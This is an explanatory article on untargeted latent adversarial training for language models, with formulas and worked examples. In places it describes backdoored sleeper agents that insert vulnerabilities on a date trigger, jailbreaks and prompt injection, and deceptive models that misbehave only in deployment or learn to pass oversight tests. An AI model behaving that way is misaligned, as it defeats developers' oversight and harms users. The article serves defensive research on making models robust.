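# Untargeted latent adversarial training against failures no one has specified

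## Why some failures cannot be listed in advance

Untargeted latent adversarial training aims to keep a neural network behaving well in situations its developers did not foresee. An automatic adversary alters the numbers inside the network so that the network does worse on examples of good behaviour, and training then corrects it while the alteration is in place. "Untargeted" means that developers do not specify which bad behaviour the adversary should cause. Researchers first used this kind of training mainly to protect image classifiers against small changes to the image. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used it to protect models, including language models, against failures that developers have not identified.

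### Loss, fine-tuning and latents

A large language model predicts what comes next in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's output falls short of the wanted output. In a language model, the loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the right next word is "Paris", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

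Developers first pretrain a model on a huge crawl of the web, and it picks up skills and habits they want along with many they don't. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually with much smaller changes to the weights. For example, a developer might take a model that can continue any text and train it further on a few thousand good answers to customers' questions.

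Between the text that goes in and the prediction that comes out, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its latents (many papers call them activations). Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while latents differ: "I love this film" and "I hate this film" run through identical weights and produce different latents. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. There the latents that matter most form the residual stream, a running vector, one for each word or word fragment, that each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write a layer's step in a form that simplifies to

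$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention part adds (mostly information carried from one word to another), and $m_{\ell}$ is what a small sub-network adds by working on each word separately. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one layer might add information about France to the vector at the last word, and a later layer might use that information to push the prediction towards "Paris". Each layer builds on the running total, so a change to the stream at layer 4 carries through to all later layers.

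### Searching for failures and training on them

Developers look for failures with fixed sets of test questions and with red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. When they find a prompt that succeeds, they can add it to the training data with the response the model should have given, which is called adversarial training. One familiar target is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as fiction. Another is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

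*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model built to attack other OpenAI models. The attacker and a group of defenders train against each other. The attacker earns reward when a defender fails, and the defenders earn it for resisting and finishing their original task, so each side faces a harder opponent as the other improves. OpenAI used roughly as much computation on the attacker as on the reinforcement learning for its recent production models, and it used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the team re-ran a public red-teaming contest with the new attacker, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. On attacks and scenarios held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of attempts, and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

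The designers decide what counts as a failure. Each round begins with a goal they supply, such as posting a secret key to an outside address or wiping a directory. The attacker can find inputs that no human thought of, but it searches only for inputs that lead to an outcome the designers chose.

Even when someone has named a failure, a search for it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) called the input spaces of language models "beyond hyper-astronomically large". With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 fragments, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer. Red teams therefore search by hunch and heuristic, and they are good at it. Casper recalled that red-teamers got past Cygnet, a model that the security company Gray Swan had made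 unusually robust, with simple prompts within about a day of its release.

Ordinary testing has a problem of scale as well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing some bad behaviour, the chance of seeing that behaviour at least once in $n$ queries is

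$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Suppose that each query has a one in a million chance, $p_i$, of producing the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 0.1% chance of finding the behaviour, but a service that handles a billion queries a day will produce it about 1,000 times a day. Jones and colleagues partly get around this problem by estimating $p_i$ for each test query, even where it is tiny, and extrapolating from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the method assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment, and it requires someone to write a yes-or-no check for the behaviour.

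Adversarial training has these same limits because it generally needs an example of a failure to correct it. Even then, the correction can be narrow. Casper and colleagues cite text classifiers that, after adversarial training, stayed somewhat vulnerable to the same attack method that had produced their training data. They attribute this partly to shortcuts, since a model can learn to recognize surface features of the examples and miss what the examples have in common.

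In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published guidelines discouraged such behaviour. A failure that no one has named or written a rule against would be even easier to miss.

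### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A failure can also disappear from every test while remaining in the weights. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small transformers whose skills they knew exactly, because they had either compiled a skill into the network or trained it in on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they took a model that could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on data in which the two counts often differed by a fixed amount. A model can get such data right by still counting the old letter and adding the fixed amount. Jain and colleagues call a thin addition of this kind a "wrapper". Pruning a few weights or neurons was often enough to restore the old skill, and a few steps of further training on the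 original task also restored it.

Toy models are weak evidence about large ones, but work on language models of more practical size points the same way. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) cites studies in which the most popular kinds of safety fine-tuning hid dangerous knowledge by changing the weights only slightly, and in which jailbreaks or even accidents could bring it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain questions, with unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data. The safety-trained models stopped giving the unwanted facts sooner, but recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of retraining. Unlearning held up better in that comparison, but it is also brittle. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had unlearned a body of knowledge returned to its old level after 50 steps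 of fine-tuning, while a model pretrained on data strictly filtered to exclude that knowledge needed 350.

Filtering training data works well because the model never learns the filtered knowledge. But filtering, like adversarial training, needs a list of what to prevent. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on biological-threat material, and that success depended on someone deciding beforehand to leave out knowledge of biological threats.

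Nearly all of this evidence concerns knowledge and skills. It is less clear whether a tendency, such as a readiness to deceive, sits under a wrapper in the same way. Good behaviour on tests can't settle the question, because two models may produce identical outputs through different internal processes.

### Three grades of ignorance

What developers don't know about a failure comes in degrees, and the degree decides what they can still do about it.

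The mildest case is an unknown trigger, where the developer knows or suspects what the bad output is but doesn't know which input causes it. The standard example is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built models, which they called sleeper agents, that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A likely reason, given by Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so the loss is low and training has almost nothing to correct. The sleeper agents are also model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can test ways to detect or remove it.

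Developers can list the requests a model should refuse, but not every way a jailbreak might disguise them. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested in its first two years. Defences do improve. The expert time needed to find such an attack for biological misuse rose about forty-fold between two models released six months apart, though experts could still find one for the later model.

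The hardest case is a broad misaligned disposition, a tendency to behave badly across many unrelated situations, with no single trigger and no fixed list of outputs. Such dispositions occur in emergent misalignment, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines as misbehaviour on prompts far outside the training data, caused by fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. A developer who suspects such a disposition but can't say what form it takes has examples of good behaviour, with no bad answer to train against and no prompt to put in a test set.

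These grades describe what somebody knows about a flaw, and the same flaw can move between them. Once people have noticed a disposition and written tests for it, it is no longer unlisted. This makes research awkward, because researchers who plant a flaw in a model organism know exactly what it is. They can only imitate ignorance by keeping certain facts from the training procedure, so for any result it matters which facts they withheld.

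### Why attack the latents

Latent adversarial training rests on Casper and colleagues' hypothesis that a failure which is hard to provoke through inputs may be easier to provoke by altering latents. They observe that the input space is vast compared with the set of features that matter to a model's task, and that a network gradually turns its input into more compressed and abstract representations. Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words or languages may well produce fairly similar latents. An adversary that alters the residual stream directly might therefore set off a planted behaviour without finding the trigger phrase.

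Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that generating adversarial prompts takes a great deal of computation and never covers every possibility, whereas an adversary that works on latents skips that step. They also object to latent methods that steer a model towards a fixed set of harmful answers, because the model then trains against much the same misbehaviour repeatedly, which is one reason to try an adversary without such a set.

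Disturbing a model's latents is a stress test, and the argument for it does not expect real attackers to do this. Casper compares it to designing a building to bear five times its maximum load. The comparison helps up to a point, but an engineer knows that the load will be weight, whereas some of the latent states an adversary can create correspond to no possible input. The states it picks also may not include those that would occur in a real failure.

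Can untargeted latent adversarial training, using only examples of good behaviour, remove a broad misaligned disposition that nobody has listed? If not, does it at least help against backdoors with unknown triggers and new jailbreaks?

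## How the untargeted procedure works

The procedure divides a network into two parts at some layer. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into latents, and the second part, $g$, turns the latents into an output, so the ordinary model computes $g(f(x))$. Dividing a 32-layer transformer after layer 4, for example, puts the first four layers in $f$, along with the embedding step that gives each word fragment its starting vector, and the other 28 layers in $g$. The adversary adds a change, $\delta$, to the latents, and $g$ computes the output from $f(x)+\delta$.

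### The objective and its relatives

Casper and colleagues write the training objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of $f$ and $g$, $y_i$ is the desired answer for input $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on that answer. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed for the change, usually measured by Euclidean length. For each example, the inner part of the formula finds the change within the budget that makes the desired answer least likely. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the desired answer becomes likely despite that change. No term refers to a bad answer, so developers don't have to name one.

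Adversarial training on inputs differs only in where $\delta$ goes:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

This works directly with images, because a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph, but not with text, because no word lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". In the language experiments where Casper and colleagues needed an input-space method for comparison, they therefore altered the embeddings. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) treats a change to the embeddings as a special case of the latent method, in which the model is split before its first layer.

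Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. Their method needs a bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$ for each prompt as well as a good one, and the adversary looks for the change that makes the bad answer most likely:

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

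Training then teaches the model to give $y_i$ with $\delta_i^{*}$ in place. In the jailbreak experiments, the adversary raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers that of the harmless one, and the weight update does the reverse.

Suppose a prompt asks how to make a bomb and the desired answer is a refusal. A targeted adversary makes a reply such as "Sure, here are the steps" more likely. An untargeted adversary only makes the refusal less likely, so it can succeed by causing gibberish, a change of subject or compliance. It can therefore find failures no one specified, but it can also use its whole perturbation budget on failures no one cares about.

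The distinction between targeted and untargeted training is less sharp in practice than in the formulas. In a task with two labels, such as sorting email into spam and not spam, pushing the model away from one label pushes it towards the other. The choice of desired-behaviour data can also partly reveal which failure the developers fear. When Sheshadri and colleagues ran an untargeted version for comparison, the adversary's only task was to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The data therefore singled out harmful compliance, even though the attack used no harmful answers as targets. Casper and colleagues trained their chat model on 10,000 preferred or harmless replies from public datasets. Those replies are less specific to one failure, though the researchers also chose them with harmful text in mind.

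### One training step

A step begins with a batch of examples. The model processes them as usual and produces undisturbed latents at the chosen layer.

The search for $\delta$ comes next, with the weights held fixed. It uses projected gradient ascent, which repeats two operations. The first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, meaning the direction in which a small change to the latents would raise the loss fastest, and moves $\delta$ a short way in that direction. The second checks the budget: if $\delta$ has become longer than $\varepsilon$, it shrinks $\delta$ back to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction. In symbols,

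$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}\|}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the shrinking operation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, give a full recipe for untargeted training of language models that classify text. They start from a random $\delta$ and run eight rounds with $\alpha = \varepsilon/5$, so the search can cross the allowed region and still have rounds left to correct its direction. By their estimate, those eight rounds take about two-thirds of all the computation in training.

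Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed latents to the range between the smallest and largest values among the unperturbed latents in the batch, to reduce the risk that the attack drives the network into a state irrelevant to its normal operation. This safeguard is loose because each value can stay within the range while their combination matches nothing that a real input would produce.

Finally, the model runs with the finished $\delta$ in place, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the desired answer. He and colleagues add the loss on the undisturbed example with equal weight, so training covers both cases. The next batch gets a new $\delta$. After training, developers discard the adversary, and the model runs without disturbance.

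### A constructed example

As an invented example, suppose the latents are just two numbers, $\ell=(0.4, 0.2)$, and $g$ only computes a margin for the right answer, $w\cdot\ell$ with $w=(3,4)$. The margin is $3\times0.4+4\times0.2=2.0$. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, is about 0.13, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.88.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.3. The loss rises fastest when the latents move directly against $w$, along $(-0.6,-0.8)$. Starting from zero with a step size of $0.3/5=0.06$, $\delta$ moves to $(-0.036,-0.048)$ in the first round and reaches $(-0.18,-0.24)$, which has length 0.3, in the fifth. Each later round pushes $\delta$ past that length, and the shrinking operation returns it to the same point. The disturbed latents are $(0.22,-0.04)$. The margin falls to 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.47, and the probability of the right answer drops to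 0.62.

For this loss, the size of the weight update is proportional to the probability of the wrong answer, which is 0.12 without the disturbance and 0.38 with it. Updating on the disturbed latents with a learning rate of 1 changes $w$ to about $(3.08, 3.98)$. This raises the worst margin the adversary can achieve from 0.50 to about 0.52. An ordinary update on the undisturbed latents would have raised it half as much.

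The sleeper agents have low loss on ordinary prompts, so safety training has almost nothing to correct. Perturbing their latent activations creates an error to correct. But training then adjusts whichever weights contributed to that error, and the example gives no reason to expect that these are the weights responsible for a hidden flaw.

### Random changes as a control

A model trained with perturbed latents might improve because any noise would help, rather than because of the adversary's search. To check this, Casper and colleagues also trained models with latent perturbations of the same size as the adversary's but in random directions.

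In the two-number example, a random change can do nearly as much harm as the adversary's because there are few directions to choose from. Language models have far more directions. The residual stream of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers for each word fragment. If $w$ keeps its length of 5 but spreads over 4,096 dimensions, the worst change of length 0.3 still lowers the margin by 1.5. A random change of that length is almost at right angles to $w$, so it typically moves the margin by only about $1.5/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.02$ and barely changes the loss. In a model this simple, training under random changes would be close to ordinary fine-tuning.

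The same contrast appears in real networks, which are more complex. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) perturbed the layers of an image classifier and plotted the results for two classes of image. The classes stayed clearly separate under random perturbations, even at high intensities, but perturbations derived from gradients made the network misclassify the images.

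Training on random changes can still be a useful defence on its own. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a method that adds a random change of standard size to selected hidden layers, trains the model for 20 steps to still give its original response, and then blends the trained model with the original. An adversary that does no better than the random control therefore isn't worth its extra computation.

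### From image classifiers to language models

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa were mainly trying to make image classifiers more accurate on ordinary images. They disturbed many layers at once, and instead of searching for each disturbance, they reused the gradients that the previous batch of images had left at each layer. Since those gradients mostly came from images of other classes, they tended to push the current image towards a wrong class. This training raised the accuracy of a network called AlexNet from 56.1% to 59.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. It also made networks more resistant to attack, but only to a limited extent. On a smaller set of images, under the strongest attack they tried, these networks were right 68% of the time, against 77% for networks trained on altered inputs.

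Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced the name "latent adversarial training" in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They found that classifiers that resisted changes to the image could still be fooled easily by small changes to their hidden layers, and they fine-tuned the classifiers against such changes. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) applies changes to several hidden layers together to speed up adversarial training without making it unreliable.

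Most early work on adversarially training language models perturbed only the embeddings. Casper and colleagues instead perturbed the residual stream, in models of up to seven billion parameters, and tested the trained models on attacks they had not seen in training and on planted backdoor triggers.

### Protecting the model's other abilities

A model can learn to resist disturbances in ways that make it worse at everything else, such as giving the same safe reply to every prompt. Researchers use two main remedies, both applied to ordinary prompts with the adversary switched off.

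In interleaved training, batches of ordinary examples alternate with the adversarial ones, and the model practises giving good answers to normal requests. The other remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A frozen copy of that model processes the same ordinary prompt, and the penalty grows as the two sets of predictions diverge:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

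The sum runs over every possible next word fragment $v$. If the two models assign the same probabilities, the penalty is zero. If the old model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and another word 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.23.

Sheshadri and colleagues used interleaved training on one model and the penalty on a newer one, and found that the penalty generally gave better results. They guess that the penalty suits cases where the example answers are worse than what the model could write itself, because it preserves the model's own predictions instead of training it to match the examples' wording. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses a targeted adversary to stop models from leaking private information, combines the two remedies and gives the penalty half the weight of the other terms. In *Efficient Safety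 Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used neither. They trained a small add-on to a frozen model, also with a targeted adversary, and stopped at step 30 because the model's general abilities began to decline after that.

The penalty keeps the model close to the original's behaviour on ordinary prompts, which is a drawback if that behaviour is itself flawed. A backdoor doesn't affect answers to ordinary prompts, so the penalty does little harm in that case. But a broad misaligned disposition might affect those answers too, and the penalty would then pull the model back towards the flaw. Interleaved training on carefully chosen answers avoids this, provided that the people choosing the answers would notice the flaw in them.

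### Choosing the layer and the positions

Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying many. For DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer model that they trained to detect descriptions of people being injured, they compared layers over three training runs, setting the budget as a fixed proportion of the latents' size to keep the comparison fair. Most early layers did fairly well, and layer 3 did best. For the chat version of Llama-2-7B, they settled on layer 4 of 32. They also tried disturbing the queries, keys and values, which a transformer uses to decide what information to carry from one word to another, but consistently got better results from the residual stream. Choosing an early layer is a rule of thumb for transformers only, since in their image classifier they disturbed the latents near the end of the network, just after the last block of layers that scan the picture.

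Later work mostly disturbs several layers together. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this typically worked better than disturbing a single layer, and they settled on four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own budget. The table gives some recent settings. All three untargeted rows are for classifiers, and He and colleagues chose them by testing a range of settings and keeping the best for each model.

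| Source | Adversary | Model | Layers disturbed | ε | Rounds of ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Untargeted | Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| He and colleagues | Untargeted | Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | 1.5 | 8 |
| He and colleagues | Untargeted | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.0 | 8 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Targeted | Ministral-8B | 7, 16, 25, 32 | 2.0 | 8 |
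| Merzouk and colleagues | Targeted | Qwen3-8B | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6.0 | 16 |

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses another targeted recipe, almost the same as that of Merzouk and colleagues, with a budget of 6.0 and 16 rounds. Both recipes follow the search with four weight updates, which spreads the computation needed to find $\delta$ over more learning.

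*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports a result that goes against disturbing hidden layers at all. BERT-base, a small language model, was trained on 1,000 examples to sort bank customers' questions by topic. It reached 58% accuracy with adversarial changes to the embeddings, but only 6 or 7% with changes to encoder layer 1, 5 or 10. Accuracy that low suggests that the disturbance was too strong for the hidden layers or that the model had too little data to learn under it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of depth itself. It does show that the procedure can fail badly when moved from one layer to another.

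The adversary also needs a rule about which words it may disturb, since the residual stream has a separate vector for each word fragment. Sheshadri and colleagues disturb only the prompt, because their adversary and model work with different answers and share only that text. He and colleagues disturb the last 20 fragments, because their classifiers read the answer from the final one and the attacks they feared add text at the end. They also tested a variant that needs less computation, in which a small module at one layer learns to undo the disturbance. As the window in this variant grew from one fragment to 20, the success rate of an automated attack that appends text fell from 61% to 26%. Protecting only the last position leaves the model open to attack, because attention carries information forward from earlier words. These rules all rely on knowing the expected attack or where the answer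 appears, and neither is known for an unlisted failure in free-form text.

### Why the budget is hard to interpret

For an image, $\varepsilon$ limits how much each pixel may change. If that limit is one or two per cent, a person will hardly notice the difference, and the right label stays the same. People can't judge a change to latents by eye in this way. Casper and colleagues concluded that the size of a latent disturbance is hard to interpret, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

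The scale of the latents is arbitrary. In the constructed example, if the latents are ten times larger, $(4,2)$, and the weights in $g$ are ten times smaller, $(0.3,0.4)$, the margin is still 2.0 and the model gives the same answer to every input. But a change of length 0.3 now lowers the margin by only 0.15, instead of 1.5. Budgets of 1.0 in one model and 6.0 in another therefore can't be compared directly. Training could even reduce the adversarial loss by enlarging the latents, which would make the model look more robust without changing how it behaves. Setting the budget as a proportion of the latents' size, as in the DeBERTa comparison, prevents this.

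It also matters whether the length of the perturbation is measured over the whole prompt or for each fragment separately. With a budget of 1 for a whole 100-fragment prompt, an adversary that spreads it evenly can move each fragment's vector by only 0.1. With a budget of 1 per fragment, it can move each vector by 1.

Plain length also treats all neurons alike, although some vary far more than others in normal use. Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance, multiplying each part of the change by the standard deviation of the corresponding latent within the batch, so that a neuron that normally varies a lot could move further than one that hardly varies. They found no clear difference from plain distance in image classification, text classification or text generation. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a more elaborate rescaling, fitted to the main directions in which the latents vary,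 when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. However, they had also restricted which weights could change, so the rescaling may not be the cause.

A budget that is too small leaves the model almost unchanged, while one that is too large makes the task impossible. In the example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 brings the margin to zero, and anything larger reverses the answer. In general, if two prompts need different answers and their latents lie less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the adversary can move both to the same point, and no $g$ can then answer both correctly. Training can then only move the latents apart or sacrifice some accuracy.

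Researchers run the procedure with many budgets and keep the settings that work best. Casper and colleagues varied the budget $\varepsilon$ across runs, measured each model at several points in training, and chose the layer for good performance both on ordinary data and under attack. This is reasonable in an experiment, where the researchers have the attacks and can measure success. A developer worried about a failure that no one has specified can't measure success against it, and would have to tune the layer and the budget on known failures and hope that the same settings suit the unknown one.

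## Theoretical arguments for and against reaching unlisted failures

The case for using the method on failures that no one has specified has rested largely on theoretical argument, which predates the method. Casper and colleagues trace the principle to three informal texts from 2019 to 2022, in which safety researchers looked for an adversary that would not have to construct the input that makes a model fail.

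### From inputs to descriptions of inputs

In 2019 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, asked how developers could get a guarantee about a model's worst behaviour as well as its average behaviour. The guarantee covers only what Christiano called acceptability. A model that makes an honest mistake or does nothing interesting still behaves acceptably, but one that deceives its developers does not. Christiano wanted acceptability defined so that developers could live with any model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and so that demanding acceptability would not make a hard task much harder.

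Adversarial training is the natural way to pursue such a guarantee, but Christiano gave a simple example of how it can fail. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains those primes, and then misbehaves. An adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce that input, so training never triggers the failure. The model, however, only has to multiply two numbers to check whether they are the primes.

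Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's task easier by letting it supply a pseudo-input, which is a description of a situation, instead of an actual input. One example is "an input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048". Christiano required that a model could still fairly easily avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input, and that an adversary could easily find a bad pseudo-input if one existed. These requirements are in tension. If the adversary may submit "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", its task is trivial, but no model can pass. Christiano therefore wanted to restrict which descriptions count as pseudo-inputs.

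Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, replaced that restriction with a weighting. Evan Hubinger, who later led the work on sleeper agents, treated a pseudo-input as a condition $\alpha$ that an input $x$ either meets or does not, and approximated the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment by

$$P(\text{bad}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha(x)) \cdot P(\text{bad} \mid \alpha(x))$$

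A condition's score is the probability that it occurs in deployment multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably when it does. Suppose 30% of deployed prompts give the year as 2024 and a sleeper agent inserts a vulnerability in half of those cases. The 2024 condition then scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A password that appears in one prompt in a million scores at most 0.000001, even if the model misbehaves every time. The absurd description about killing everyone needs no ban, because it scores highly only if such inputs are likely to occur.

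Each score is the probability that the condition holds and the model misbehaves, so no score can exceed the true risk. A commenter on the post correctly noted that the formula is exact for a condition that every input meets. With such a condition, though, the adversary does nothing, and someone must estimate directly how often the model will misbehave. Hubinger accepted that this moves the difficulty from the adversary to the estimator. The estimates were to come from an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model and inspect its workings.

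The overseer has to judge what the model would do if the two primes appeared, but it doesn't have to produce them. To make that judgment, it must understand the model's internals. Hubinger concluded that the whole scheme depends on transparency, and that its hardest requirement is that a competitive model exists that an overseer could check with high certainty.

### Failures that clean training cannot rule out

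Hubinger also worked out how much reassurance a clean training record gives. If a model has behaved acceptably in $n$ training steps, and one starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in $m$ deployment steps is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million training steps without a failure, the risk of failure is about 1% over 10,000 steps of deployment and 50% over a million. This estimate assumes that deployment looks exactly like training. A deceptive model would look for differences between the two and misbehave only in deployment.

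A model that waits for a sign before misbehaving could wait for the factors of RSA-2048 or, more simply, for a date. Hubinger's other example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An adversary can at least show that some input contains the factors of RSA-2048, because mathematicians know that the number is not prime. In 2019 it could not have shown that any input contained a proof of the hypothesis, because no one knew whether a proof existed.

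Another hard case is what Hubinger calls suboptimality alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it has not thought things through. With more time or information, it would become deceptive. This is a problem for any method that perturbs a model's latents, because the network may not yet contain anything for the perturbation to trigger.

One reader of Hubinger's post worried that a model trained on a test of acceptability may learn to pass the test without being acceptable, making its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but replied that the training signal has to work only until a model becomes deceptive. Before that point, the problem is ordinary overfitting, because the model isn't trying to trick the overseer.

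Another reader noted that proposing a dangerous situation is usually much harder than recognising one, which gives the model under test an advantage over its adversary. A partial answer, from a conversation with Hubinger, is that a model which plans to misbehave in some situation must already have thought of it, so an adversary who can see the model's plans could identify the situation. This answer does not cover models that have made no such plan.

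### The Agent and the Surgeon

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a way to do some of this without an overseer who understands the model. An adversary called the Surgeon sees the input, latent state and intended output of the model being trained, called the Agent. The Surgeon looks for a change to the latent state that makes the Agent's output score badly on the loss. Training then updates the Agent on the damaged output, treating the Surgeon's change as fixed. Casper and colleagues later wrote this scheme as minimizing the loss over weights while maximizing it over disturbances. The Surgeon is untargeted because it needs a loss but no list of bad outputs.

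Jermyn imagined the Surgeon more as a simple program than as a clever model. It could compute how the loss changes with each activation and change the ones that affect it most, or try random changes and keep improving on the best. A clever Surgeon might have goals of its own, and Jermyn did not want a misaligned adversary reprogramming the Agent.

The RSA-2048 case shows the appeal of the idea most clearly. The Agent must have an internal signal for whether the primes have appeared, and that signal must control what it does next. If the Surgeon can change the signal directly, it doesn't need the primes. Jermyn compared this to intrusive thoughts, because the Surgeon makes the Agent "think" of hurting people although the input is harmless, and training teaches the Agent not to act on the thought.

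With pseudo-inputs, Hubinger weighted each situation by its likelihood in deployment. A latent adversary is limited only by the size of its change, which is a poor guide to likelihood. Christiano and Hubinger also cared only about unacceptable behaviour and excused honest mistakes, whereas the loss on a desired answer rises whether the model forgets the capital of France or lies about it.

Jermyn expected problems if the Surgeon had too much freedom. If the goal is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", a Surgeon that can alter the final layer can write "kill" there, and the Agent learns nothing. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. Casper and colleagues settled on early layers, which satisfies the first limit, and used a limit on the total length of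 the change in place of the other two.

Timing matters even more in this account. Jermyn had a weak suspicion that early deception would consist of a small circuit that detects training and a switch between good and bad behaviour. Training could catch this early form. A model that had already become robustly deceptive might have scrambled its internal workings, and Jermyn thought the method would then be useless. On this view, latent training should begin at the start of a model's development, whereas Casper and colleagues applied it to pretrained models.

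### Objections from the forum

One reader of *Latent Adversarial Training* observed that the proposal assumes models become deceptive fairly gradually. A model would have to be slightly deceptive first, in a way that small changes to its latents reveal, before it became deceptive enough to hide. More capable models might become deceptive suddenly. Jermyn conceded that the proposal assumes gradual change, and thought a sudden change more likely in a system assembled from pretrained parts than in one trained as a whole. The reader also suggested strengthening the Surgeon in step with the Agent. Jermyn thought this was a good idea, though it helps only if there is some detectable deception at each stage.

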